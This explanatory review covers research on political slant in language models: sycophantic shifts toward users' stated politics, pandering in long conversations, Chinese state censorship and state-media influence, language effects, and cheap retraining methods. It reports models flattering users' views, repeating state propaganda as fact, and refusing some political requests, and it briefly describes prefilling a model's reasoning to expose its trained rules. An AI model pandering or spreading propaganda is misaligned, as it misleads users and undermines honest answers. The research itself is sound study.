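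When the user gave no introduction, the six models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of these questions. When the user wrote "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the figure fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, to between 14 and 43 percent, which left all six closer to Republicans on most questions. The matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised the figure only to between 85 and 93 percent. Measured by distance, the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one.

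Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models assume by default that an unidentified user wants a left-leaning answer. A political questionnaire looks like it comes from a researcher, and models may associate researchers with the left, so their answers would partly be tailored to that presumed user. If so, labeling the user progressive adds little to what the model already assumed, while labeling the user conservative corrects that assumption.

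To test this, the researchers asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. When users didn't introduce themselves, the models named the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for self-described progressives and 19 percent for self-described conservatives. When the researchers asked the models to describe the likely user, 94 percent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, a pollster or something similar. Models that initially leaned further left moved further right for conservative users, with a correlation of 0.80.

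### An imagined researcher or a real default?

A simpler explanation could be that the models have a real left-leaning default, tend to accommodate whoever is asking, and have little room to move further left. This would produce the same asymmetry without any imagined researcher.

The best evidence for deciding between the two explanations is a small follow-up test, which Törnberg and Schimmel describe as exploratory. They introduced the user as an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework, or a retiree filling in a mailed survey. If the default answers were mostly an attempt to please a left-leaning academic, replacing the academic with a retiree should have moved them a lot. For the retiree, the models' answers moved an average of 0.03 away from those of Democrats, compared with 0.47 for the conservative. The ordinary American had about the same effect as the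 retiree, and the student had almost none. GPT-5 moved more than average, by 0.11 for the retiree and 0.14 for the ordinary American, so some of its lean may be an attempt to please an imagined academic. DeepSeek-R1 moved slightly closer to Democrats for all three.

The models' descriptions of the imagined researcher also give the theory little support. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models rated this person 3.9 on average, almost exactly in the middle. Strongly Democratic answers are hard to explain as attempts to please a moderate. The 75 percent figure is stronger evidence, but a model might predict that people want the Democratic answer simply because it treats that answer as normal or correct. The researchers acknowledge that the reasons a model gives may not match what produced its answer.

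Much of the asymmetry is a ceiling effect. If a model is already closer to Democrats on about 74 percent of questions, that share can rise by only 26 points but can fall by 74. As a proportion of the largest possible shift in each direction, the two effects are fairly similar. Using the midpoint of each range, the progressive label produced a little over half of the possible shift and the conservative label about three-fifths.

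The ratio of eight exaggerates the difference because its denominator is close to zero. The models had to answer with a single letter, which can't match the spread of answers in a group whose members disagree. Once a model picks the answer nearest to the typical Democrat's, it can't get any closer. When the researchers collected four responses to each question instead of one, the average movement towards Democrats disappeared, but the large rightward shift hardly changed. The ratio therefore has no stable value.

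The correlation of 0.80 doesn't show which explanation is right. It is based on six models, and a model that starts further left has to move further to reach the same conservative answer, whatever the reason for its starting position. Törnberg and Schimmel note that a ceiling would produce this pattern.

The conservative label might also work as an instruction. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can be read as a request for a conservative Republican's view, and following that instruction isn't quite the same as flattering the user. The researchers think this contributes to the result but can't explain all of it. Another version of the test gives them some support. In it, the user claimed to work for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That introduction doesn't ask for a particular perspective, but it still moved the answers to the right, though by less.

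So the evidence favours a real default lean combined with accommodation and a ceiling. The imagined researcher could contribute to the lean in particular models, but nobody has shown that the lean would disappear without it, and Törnberg and Schimmel don't claim to have. Whatever the explanation, their more important result is that a conservative who mentions their politics may get very different answers from those in a published audit.

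A user's politics can also affect answers without being stated in every message. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) entered partisan opinions into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, which carry over between conversations, then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers differed according to the stored opinions. With no opinions stored, the answers were most like those for left-leaning users, which again fits either explanation. Operators, who write the system prompt, can have a larger effect than users. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated a user's political label from a stated opinion and found that both moved the models less than a system prompt that assigned the model a political persona.

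### Longer conversations

Most of these tests use one short question. In real conversations, a model can qualify its answers, and those answers can drift towards the user's views as the user reveals more about themselves. Whether they drift seems to depend on where the pressure to change comes from.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-plays on subjects such as union membership and neighbourhood surveillance. In each role-play's four stages, the model faced a conflict, weighed competing loyalties, named its non-negotiable demands before a deadline, and reflected on what it had sacrificed. Three models scored the responses for ten political values, and the researchers combined these scores into a single score from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Two of the judges, Grok and Claude, were also among the eight models tested.

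The models were more willing to take a side during the role-plays, averaging 4.5 on a five-point scale of commitment, compared with 3.1 when asked a direct question. But their positions moved only 0.6 points to the left on average between the first and last stages. Grok moved the most, 8.4 points to the right. It was also the only model to score right of centre, although the paper gives three different averages for it, between −8 and −23, and the one closest to zero isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The other seven scored left of centre, but the scale makes them look more left-wing than they are. The judges gave a deliberately balanced answer 15.5 points, so a model like Claude, with an average of about 25, is closer to balance than its score suggests.

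The pressure in these role-plays comes from the plot, so they don't show whether a model adjusts its answers to suit a user whose politics are known. Timoneda (2026) tested this in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, using 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The scripted user spent seven messages revealing a view on a topic, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models scored each answer that took a position. For abortion, the scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

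The systems behaved very differently:

| System | Share of abortion answers that took no position | Average position when it took one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 8.4 for strong liberals, 4.8 for strong conservatives |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 8.2 for strong liberals, 0.1 for strong conservatives |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | left of centre for everyone, most of all for liberals |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 4.1 for strong liberals, 0.1 for strong conservatives |
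| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | none |

Timoneda counts an answer that sets out both sides without choosing as a refusal, so many of the refusals in the middle column would count as good behaviour in Anthropic's own audit. Counting this way also means that some averages in the last column come from a small minority of answers. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in no more than 5 percent of its answers to anyone else. Some of the positions it took with strongly conservative users were liberal and others conservative, so it didn't consistently agree with them.

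GPT-5.5's answers on abortion help check the eightfold asymmetry in Törnberg and Schimmel's results, because its default score left room to move both ways. It scored 6.8 with no information about the user, and moved about 1.6 points towards strong liberals and 2.0 towards strong conservatives. This near symmetry is roughly what we'd expect if a ceiling caused most of the asymmetry, though it comes from one issue and a newer model, and the default score uses only first answers. Because of its default lean, GPT-5.5 only came down to the middle of the scale even for strong conservatives.

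On the other topics, the systems didn't always accommodate the user. All six agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, where little is at stake, but condemned Nazism even to a user who sympathised with it. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave climate sceptics almost the same answers they gave everyone else. Gemma avoided taking a position with sceptics about half the time. Grok accommodated sceptics even on this matter of fact. It scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it knew nothing about the user but 6.8 with strong sceptics, and about a quarter of its answers to sceptics took their side outright.

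*AI Pandering* (2026) reports more worrying results. It had AI-controlled users talk with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots converged on the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user. The convergence rate is hard to interpret alone, since a left-leaning model will agree with many liberals without pandering. The differences in confidence are more troubling because a fixed lean can't explain them.

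This seems to conflict with Timoneda's finding that chatbots held firm on settled questions, including vaccine safety in an additional test. The two audits may cover different parts of the conversation. Timoneda mostly scores the reply to a direct question, and a chatbot can move toward the user's view before anyone asks one. When he scored the earlier replies in the abortion conversations, DeepSeek's response to the user's last statement of opinion averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals. DeepSeek then declined to take a position on most of the direct questions. The drift that Vetto found when chatbots faced sustained pressure in long conversations is consistent with this explanation.

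### Extreme positions that cancel out

A model's slant can also vary from one issue to the next. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 31 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and 60,000 American voters. They argue that the models' average lean looks small because strong positions in opposite directions offset each other. Mistral Nemo, for example, was strongly liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion, but strongly conservative on gun control and policing. GPT-4o came closest to being consistently partisan, with nearly all its positions near those of strong Democrats or further left.

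The average lean looks larger or smaller depending on the comparison. The models fell between Democrats and Republicans on the main dimension that separates the parties in Congress. On a second dimension, which the researchers associate with civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86 percent of Democratic legislators. Compared with voters, the models were mostly close to Democrats, and the most conservative ones were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

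Aldahoul and colleagues measure inconsistency by coding each conservative answer to the voter survey as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and calculating the variance. With only two possible answers, this is simply

variance = 1 − (average answer)²

The survey makes a model support or oppose each policy in a single word, so the model can't express a mild opinion, and one with an average of zero must have the highest possible variance. The median voter's variance of about 0.8 corresponds to giving 72 percent of answers on one side, and the 0.6 of strong partisans to 82 percent. Most models were about as consistent as strong partisans. Variance adds little to what the average lean already shows, so the evidence for offsetting positions comes from the breakdown by issue. Even there, models look extreme partly because of the format. A model that gives the conservative answer to every question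 about guns will look more extreme than the average strong Republican, who occasionally gives the liberal one.

Studies of longer answers suggest that the pattern doesn't come only from forced-choice questions. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) had 7,434 people evaluate models' answers to 200 prompts from Reddit users. On average, every model except Grok got more approval from liberals than from conservatives, but the leans varied by issue. Grok's answers did better with liberals on some issues and with conservatives on others, and on a few issues most of the models' answers did better with conservatives. In Khetan and Khetan's role-plays, several models with left-leaning averages opposed a $25 minimum wage, and none supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools.

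### What "consistent" can mean

A consistent slant can mean that a model leans the same way on average, gives the same answer however a question is worded, or gives the same answer to every user. Most of the models in these studies lean left on average across a wide range of wordings, but far fewer give the same answer to every version of a question. Whether they give every user the same answer depends on the model and the topic.

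An audit that reports only a model's average score can miss substantial changes in how the model treats different users. Timoneda compared saved Grok 3 conversations from February 2026 with Grok 4.3 conversations from July. With every refusal scored as a 5, the two versions averaged 5.1 and 4.7 on abortion. But when Grok 3 took a position, its answers averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but no longer agreed with liberals, and its answers to liberals averaged between 3.9 and 4.7.

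A model can give everyone the same answer and still be slanted. DeepSeek kept giving pro-government answers on Tibet and the South China Sea, whatever Alali and colleagues tried. An average of zero doesn't establish neutrality either, because the model may be giving each side the answers it wants to hear. Someone who retrains a model until its Political Compass score reaches the centre could end up with a balanced model, a sycophantic one, or one whose answers no longer depend on the questions.

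## Do models express the viewpoint of a country?

Many models express a country's viewpoint, though how strongly depends on the subject and the language of the question. The clearest case is Chinese models, which often avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors and sometimes repeat its positions as fact. American models have a milder slant, and tend to describe China's leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to satisfy Chinese law, as Chinese companies do, so the most likely source of their models' slant is state-controlled media in the training text, which can affect a model built anywhere.

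### What Chinese law requires

A 2023 regulation from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which answers directly to the Communist Party's Central Committee, requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, explains that in practice answers may not encourage the overthrow of the socialist system or harm "the image of the state". The regulation also requires training data to stay within what the Party considers accurate and reliable.

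Before a company can offer a model to the Chinese public, it must file documents with the regulator, including its guidelines for labelling and vetting training data, the questions it used to test the model, and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that will cut an answer short. The regulator's staff reportedly also test the model. A keyword list can work as a filter in the app, but vetting the training data affects the weights.

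The regulator doesn't publish its criteria for passing. The best clue is a set of sample test questions that seem to come from a standards committee under its authority. One question, listed under separatism, asks how to use social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan. Another, about controversial art in public places, is listed under incitement to subvert the state. The only question about biological weapons concerns people who accuse a country, without evidence, of developing them. The questions cover far more than a few notorious events, so testing a model only on the Tiananmen Square massacre will show little about how closely it follows the official line.

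### State media in the training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments can shape models they don't regulate, because state media publish enormous amounts of text, often for free. Five of its six studies concern China. For these, the researchers had 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

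They first looked for this material in CulturaX, a public collection of training text taken from the web. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with the state articles. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was 3 to 24 percent among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, but near the overall rate among documents about football and the weather. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of the material.

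OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorised phrases typical of the state articles. They gave five models the first ten words of 1,000 such twenty-word phrases and counted how often each model supplied the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for phrases typical of the rest of CulturaX. The state phrases were also harder to predict, so lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation. This is good evidence that the models were trained on text from state media, but it doesn't show that this text changed their answers.

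To test that, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model that had been trained on relatively little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one copy on news articles that the government had scripted, and another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched for topic and date. They trained a third on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated text. They then gave each copy the same standard post-training in English.

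After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions about China's government more favourably than the original Llama almost 80 percent of the time. Training on the other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages answered yes. The model trained on scripted news answered that China was a democratic country.

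This is the only one of the six studies that changes the training text, so only it can show that state media cause a slant. Scripted news had a larger effect than ordinary Chinese web pages, so Chinese text in general does not explain the slant. It also had a larger effect than matched articles about the same events, so the events do not explain it either.

It's much harder to tell how large the effect is in a commercial model. Llama 2's training data had little earlier Chinese text to counterbalance the new articles, which were concentrated near the end of training. Companies train their models on state media mixed with a vast amount of other text. The 80 percent figure also measures only how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but acknowledge they can't know how closely their training method resembles what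 companies do.

The new slant was strongest in Chinese. It carried over most to languages that share many tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese. If commercial models work the same way, they should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers tested this next.

Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one from a Chinese prompt and one from an English prompt, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time. For questions on other subjects, the figure was about 50 percent, as expected by chance. When a language model did the judging, the figures for questions about China were 69 percent for answers from Claude Sonnet, 73 for GPT-3.5,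 84 for GPT-4o and 88 for Claude Opus. These models are all old, but the researchers say they replicated the result with the newest ones available when they published. They also found the same pattern with questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The language of the prompt clearly causes this difference, since the question is otherwise the same, but the reason is less certain. Chinese writing that is independent of the state may also be more favourable to China than English writing is. Another possible factor is that models infer from a question in Chinese that the user is Chinese, and adjust their answers to suit. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but showed no clear difference for Britain and the United States. Either state media or adjustment to a Chinese user's presumed sympathies could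 produce that pattern.

For the last study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries other than China, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language, and compared models' answers in that language with their answers in English. In countries with less press freedom, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government. The pattern remained when they replaced English with Chinese or Spanish and when they used other measures of press freedom. This is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom also differ from the rest in wealth, in how much their citizens write online and in how well models handle their languages.

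Waight and colleagues concede that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence best fits all six. The studies make it reasonable to conclude that state media have an effect, but they don't establish its size in any particular commercial model. A smaller test with national vaccination schedules suggested that institutions other than authoritarian governments can have a similar influence if they publish a lot of consistent text in a language with few other sources.

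### What tests of Chinese models find

Official guidance can appear in a model's answers as a refusal, one-sided framing or a false statement. Colville and colleagues found at least one of these in models from each of the ten companies they tested, including foreign companies that build on Chinese models. They started a new conversation for every question, usually ran the model outside the company's own app, and asked three times when they doubted the first answer. A single guided answer was enough to count against a company, and their qualitative report gives no overall rates, so the finding doesn't show how common such answers are.

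A country's viewpoint is easiest to notice in a model's refusals. DeepSeek refused an English question about how anonymous groups could organise cross-border protests. When the word "anonymous" was removed from the question, it offered a short list of suggestions and told protesters to obey local laws. Alibaba's Qwen3 refused some questions that the older Qwen2.5 had answered, and its refusals often used the language of official statements.

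One-sided framing is easier to miss. Qwen2.5 looked almost uncensored at first because it could discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages. But when asked about China's international reputation, it grouped the criticisms under one heading and surrounded them with China's replies. DeepSeek wouldn't say how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and instead described the government's "swift" response. Colville and colleagues call answers like these "soft propaganda", and reserve "hard propaganda" for short, firm, slogan-filled statements of the official position.

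Estonia's foreign intelligence service also tested DeepSeek. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the service concluded that the model left out key facts about Estonia's security and inserted Chinese propaganda. In one example from the test, described in *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, the Estonians asked about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine. DeepSeek's answer vaguely acknowledged international concern and added, unprompted, that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

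Some answers are false. An answer from one of DeepSeek's open models claimed there was no evidence that Uyghur detention camps existed, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, although a derivative of the same model acknowledged them. Qwen3's response to Colville and colleagues described accusations of human rights violations in Xinjiang as "an outright lie by people with bad intentions". The model's English answers defended the government aggressively, while its Thai and Hindi answers cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

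Colville and colleagues also tried to expose the instructions behind such answers. They wrote the opening of Qwen3's private reasoning themselves, including a line that had the model recall its training on "what to say about China" and begin a numbered list of rules. The model continued the list with rules such as keeping the answer positive and avoiding criticism. The researchers take these rules as evidence of what Alibaba taught the model, but their opening implied that there were rules, and a language model will readily invent a plausible continuation. The slanted answers are better evidence because the researchers didn't write any part of them.

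The best sources on rates are the tests by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. So most answers didn't contain these talking points, despite the fourfold difference. The measure also counts falsehoods and misleading framing together, so it can't show how often DeepSeek's answers contain something untrue.

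CAISI isn't neutral, since its announcement quotes the commerce secretary on the danger of "adversary AI", but not all of its later results support American companies' case. In December 2025, CAISI published a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a larger set of questions, Kimi agreed on average with about 26 percent of the relevant Party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI called it "relatively uncensored" in English, Spanish and Arabic.

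That seems to contradict Colville and colleagues, who also questioned Kimi in English and found that its weights closely followed the government's positions. The two tests probably measure different things. Colville and colleagues chose a few subjects on which the government is especially sensitive and looked for any sign of guidance. CAISI averaged over a whole set of questions and counted agreement with particular talking points, which might miss a refusal or a careful omission. The result from Colville and colleagues is therefore more relevant to whether Kimi is safe to use for questions about Xinjiang.

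The guidance can also spread to subjects that have nothing to do with China, apparently because models that have learned to be careful about a topic don't always limit that caution to one country. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* tested models with questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to Chinese government messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about a quarter, sometimes without mentioning the other country. When Colville and colleagues asked Kimi in English about cross-border protests without naming a country, it answered about China, saying that protests there must comply with national law.

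### Censorship in the app and in the weights

Colville and colleagues put the same questions to Kimi's weights, run on Hugging Face without internet access, and to Moonshot's international chatbot, which could search the web. The weights gave the Chinese government's positions on religious freedom, Xinjiang and Taiwan's democracy. The chatbot gave balanced answers on some of these subjects, drawing on sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others, it began to answer from international sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal.

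Moonshot's chatbot was therefore more open than the weights on some questions and more censored on others. A filter seems to have interrupted the answers that were cut off, and Moonshot had registered with the Chinese regulator an algorithm that blocks "illegal and harmful information". Someone who downloads the weights avoids that filter but also loses the web search. Colville and colleagues think the search explains the more balanced answers, but they can't be sure because Moonshot had also given the online version additional training.

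Web search didn't remove the slant entirely. When the researchers asked for Uyghur cultural preservation programmes, the open-weights model recommended none. The chatbot, which used web search, recommended two, and its first choice was always a study tour of southern Xinjiang run by two universities, one in mainland China and one in Hong Kong. Students from both have taken part in trips to the region that serve official publicity. The same question about Tibet or Taiwan produced several international sources.

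Colville and colleagues found almost no official guidance in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, but some of the highest levels in its R1-0528. DeepSeek built both from the same pretrained model and gave R1-Zero much less post-training. This suggests that post-training is responsible for most of the guidance in R1-0528, which might make it easier for users to remove with further training. It's an informal comparison, though, and the models differ in other ways, including how well they follow instructions.

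A test outside the company's app may still not use the original weights. Colville and colleagues warn that some hosting companies run altered versions of a model, and that one popular service switches between hosts without telling the user. Using a Chinese company's own service from abroad doesn't necessarily avoid the censorship either. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots in simplified Chinese with the accounts' location set to New York, and all three kept strictly to the official narrative.

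### When a model's nationality is a poor guide

Models don't always favour the leaders of their home countries. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked four models to rate six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on several policy areas. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi Jinping, and also gave Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy good ratings. When asked about countries in English, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest and Russia and China lowest. Mistral, a French model, didn't rate Macron any higher than the other models did. Grok rated Zelenskyy highly even though Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, was publicly attacking him at the time.

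DeepSeek still looks biased in comparison with the three Western models. It rated Xi and Vladimir Putin higher than they did, and it rated Xi higher in Chinese than in English. Chang and colleagues think that DeepSeek learned mostly Western views from its training text and that something, perhaps its post-training, moderated them. Once, when they asked for a rating of Xi with reasons, its reasoning included a note to avoid commenting on domestic policies, and its answer contained the statement "we resolutely support President Xi Jinping's leadership". DeepSeek generated that reasoning without a prewritten opening, so it is stronger evidence of a trained rule than Qwen3's list.

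The same study tested whether favouring a leader makes a model more likely to agree with flattering falsehoods, such as that Putin rides bears. The researchers assigned DeepSeek and GPT-4o a favourability rating for each leader, and the models agreed more with the flattering claims when the rating was higher. This mostly shows that the models can play a role. It doesn't establish that DeepSeek's own, milder preference for Xi leads it to agree with false claims about him.

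Models from the same country can also differ. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, gave seven open-weight models pairs of imaginary conflicts that were identical except that the attacker and the victim had swapped names. A language model scored how unevenly each pair of answers treated the two countries, from 0 to 15. Any two long answers will differ somewhat, so the researchers also used fictional countries and real ones without recent conflicts as controls:

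country effect = average score for rival countries − average score for controls

All seven models had a positive country effect, from 0.50 for Google's Gemma 4 to 2.11 for the smaller of two Qwen3.5 models. The Qwen models were especially uneven when China was involved. They scored 1.6 and 2.4 points higher on pairs that included China than on other pairs of rival countries. The difference was at most 0.55 points for every other model, including MiniMax-M2.7, which is also Chinese. Much of the Qwen models' unevenness came from dismissing a scenario as factually wrong when one country was the attacker but accepting it when the roles were reversed. The scores measure how unequal the treatment was, so by themselves they don't show which country benefited.

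A difference between languages does not always reflect a government's viewpoint. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass test in English, Spanish and French. GPT-3.5's economic score changed most, from −5.7 in English to −0.9 in French. GPT-5.2 moved the other way, from −5.7 to −7.4. Qwen-2.5, the only Chinese model, barely changed, staying between −6.3 and −6.0. New translations of the questionnaire produced much the same pattern. Four or five of the ten pairs of models switched order between English and Spanish or French, though some of those models were nearly tied.

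State control of the media is unlikely to explain shifts in opposite directions between English and French. GPT-3.5's answers evidently vary with language in general, so the control questions in Waight and colleagues' study are important. The model's more favorable answers about China in Chinese would mean little if its answers on unrelated subjects had also been more favorable in Chinese, but they weren't.

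American models can also enforce another country's restrictions on speech without adopting its opinions. Osmonbekov (2026), in Fortune's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes a test of ten models, which Meta's Oversight Board ran from Australia. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests to criticise governments in countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14 percent for freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five protest flyers against Donald Trump but none of the five against Xi, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning often cited laws against insulting the monarch. Training a model not to help people break the law could have this effect without any influence from state media. The effect isn't inevitable, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

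A political party may gain influence by leaving its text open when other parties don't, much as Waight and colleagues describe for governments. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, submitted 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models with web search during Japan's 2026 lower-house election. When the profiles contained no policy opinion, the models did not uniformly lean left, and three recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party most often. Adding a left-leaning opinion made all five more likely to recommend the Communist Party. Opposing a constitutional amendment, for example, made that recommendation 37 to 98 percentage points more likely, although two other left-wing parties also opposed it.

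Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to which sources the models could access. Major Japanese newspapers block AI companies' crawlers, while the Communist Party's website is completely open. That website includes the party's newspaper, *Akahata*, which looks like an ordinary news site and was classified as one by some models. GPT-5 Mini relied mainly on party websites, chiefly the Communist Party's, in 42 percent of its answers.

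The explanation is plausible, but Grok doesn't fit it well. Grok drew mostly on national newspapers, so the blocks evidently didn't stop it from reading them, yet it produced the largest swings towards the Communist Party. The models may also have learned from their training text to associate the party with opposition to constitutional change. To settle this, researchers would have to change which websites a model can read and check whether its recommendations change.

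## How does retraining change a model's slant?

Retraining can change a model's slant quickly and cheaply. In one early experiment, a few hundred example answers and less than $300 produced a model that scored right of centre on political questionnaires. It's harder to limit the change to what the trainer intended. Training a model on right-leaning answers about economics can also change what it writes about race, and a model that learns to treat both sides evenly may still favour one side's policies.

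Someone who has a model's weights can try to change its slant in several ways. Writing a system prompt takes the least effort, followed by fine-tuning on example answers. Fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected answers takes more preparation, and further pretraining usually needs the most text and computing power.

### System prompts

An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and this can change a model's political slant substantially. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven open-weight models on the Political Compass, using a total of 200,000 invented persona descriptions. The personas shifted the models' positions, with larger shifts in the larger models.

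A prompt can also contain sample answers. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, prepared right-leaning and left-leaning answers to the same 200 economics questions. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each full set, and separately put five of the answers in its system prompt. On new economics questions, the five examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other subjects, fine-tuning had a much larger effect, although the comparison isn't quite fair because fine-tuning used 40 times as many examples.

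A prompt that asks for balance may mostly make a model more cautious. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the public instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic gives Claude in its app, using 1,000 pairs of requests about political counterparts such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. The instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for treating the two sides with similar tone and framing from 39 to 51 percent, but lowered its helpfulness score from 64 to 52 percent. When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma to answer as a centrist, its opinions also became milder but mostly stayed on the same side.

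A system prompt isn't part of the weights, so anyone who wants to publish a derivative model with a different slant has to change the weights.

### Fine-tuning on example answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts together with the answers the model should give. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which for each example is

loss = −log π(y|x)

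Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The loss falls as the example answer becomes more probable.

Rozado (2023), in *Danger in the Machine*, built RightWingGPT by fine-tuning Davinci, an OpenAI model closely related to the first ChatGPT. The training data contained 354 right-leaning answers to questions from political tests and 224 longer answers, partly inspired by conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman. Rozado used another model to rephrase the questions and enlarge the dataset. The computing for trials, training and testing cost less than $300. RightWingGPT then consistently gave right-of-centre answers on questionnaires that Rozado had kept out of the training data. The experiment showed that a small amount of data can shift a model's slant, but it didn't involve open weights, because Davinci was a closed model that OpenAI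 let customers fine-tune through its paid interface.

Rozado later made a left-wing and a right-wing version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, using text from magazines such as *The New Yorker* and *National Review*. A column quoted in *How Chatbots became Political* puts the total training cost at about $2,000.

Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions better can also change its political slant unintentionally. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two popular general-purpose datasets and repeatedly checked their answers to questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. One dataset, WildChat, consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. Training on it raised the neutral share of a small Llama model's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of the change came in the first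 9 percent of training. The other dataset, Alpaca, contains machine-written tasks and answers. Training on it barely changed the neutral share but raised the share of answers supporting immigration by 15 points.

Once a model has learned a political position from examples, prompting it to take that position may add little. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning made models such as Phi-2 and Mistral much better at representing different ideologies, and that explicit ideological prompts then improved them only marginally. The fine-tuned models still had difficulty distinguishing closely related ideologies.

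### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, which takes a lot of memory even for a model with a few billion parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses less memory by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them.

Most of a model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA leaves this matrix, W, as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

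new W = W + BA

With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, while A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each has 32,768 entries, so the trainer adjusts 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent of the 16.8 million in W. Their product is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so it can change every entry of W, but only in a limited set of patterns. A higher rank allows more patterns and takes more memory.

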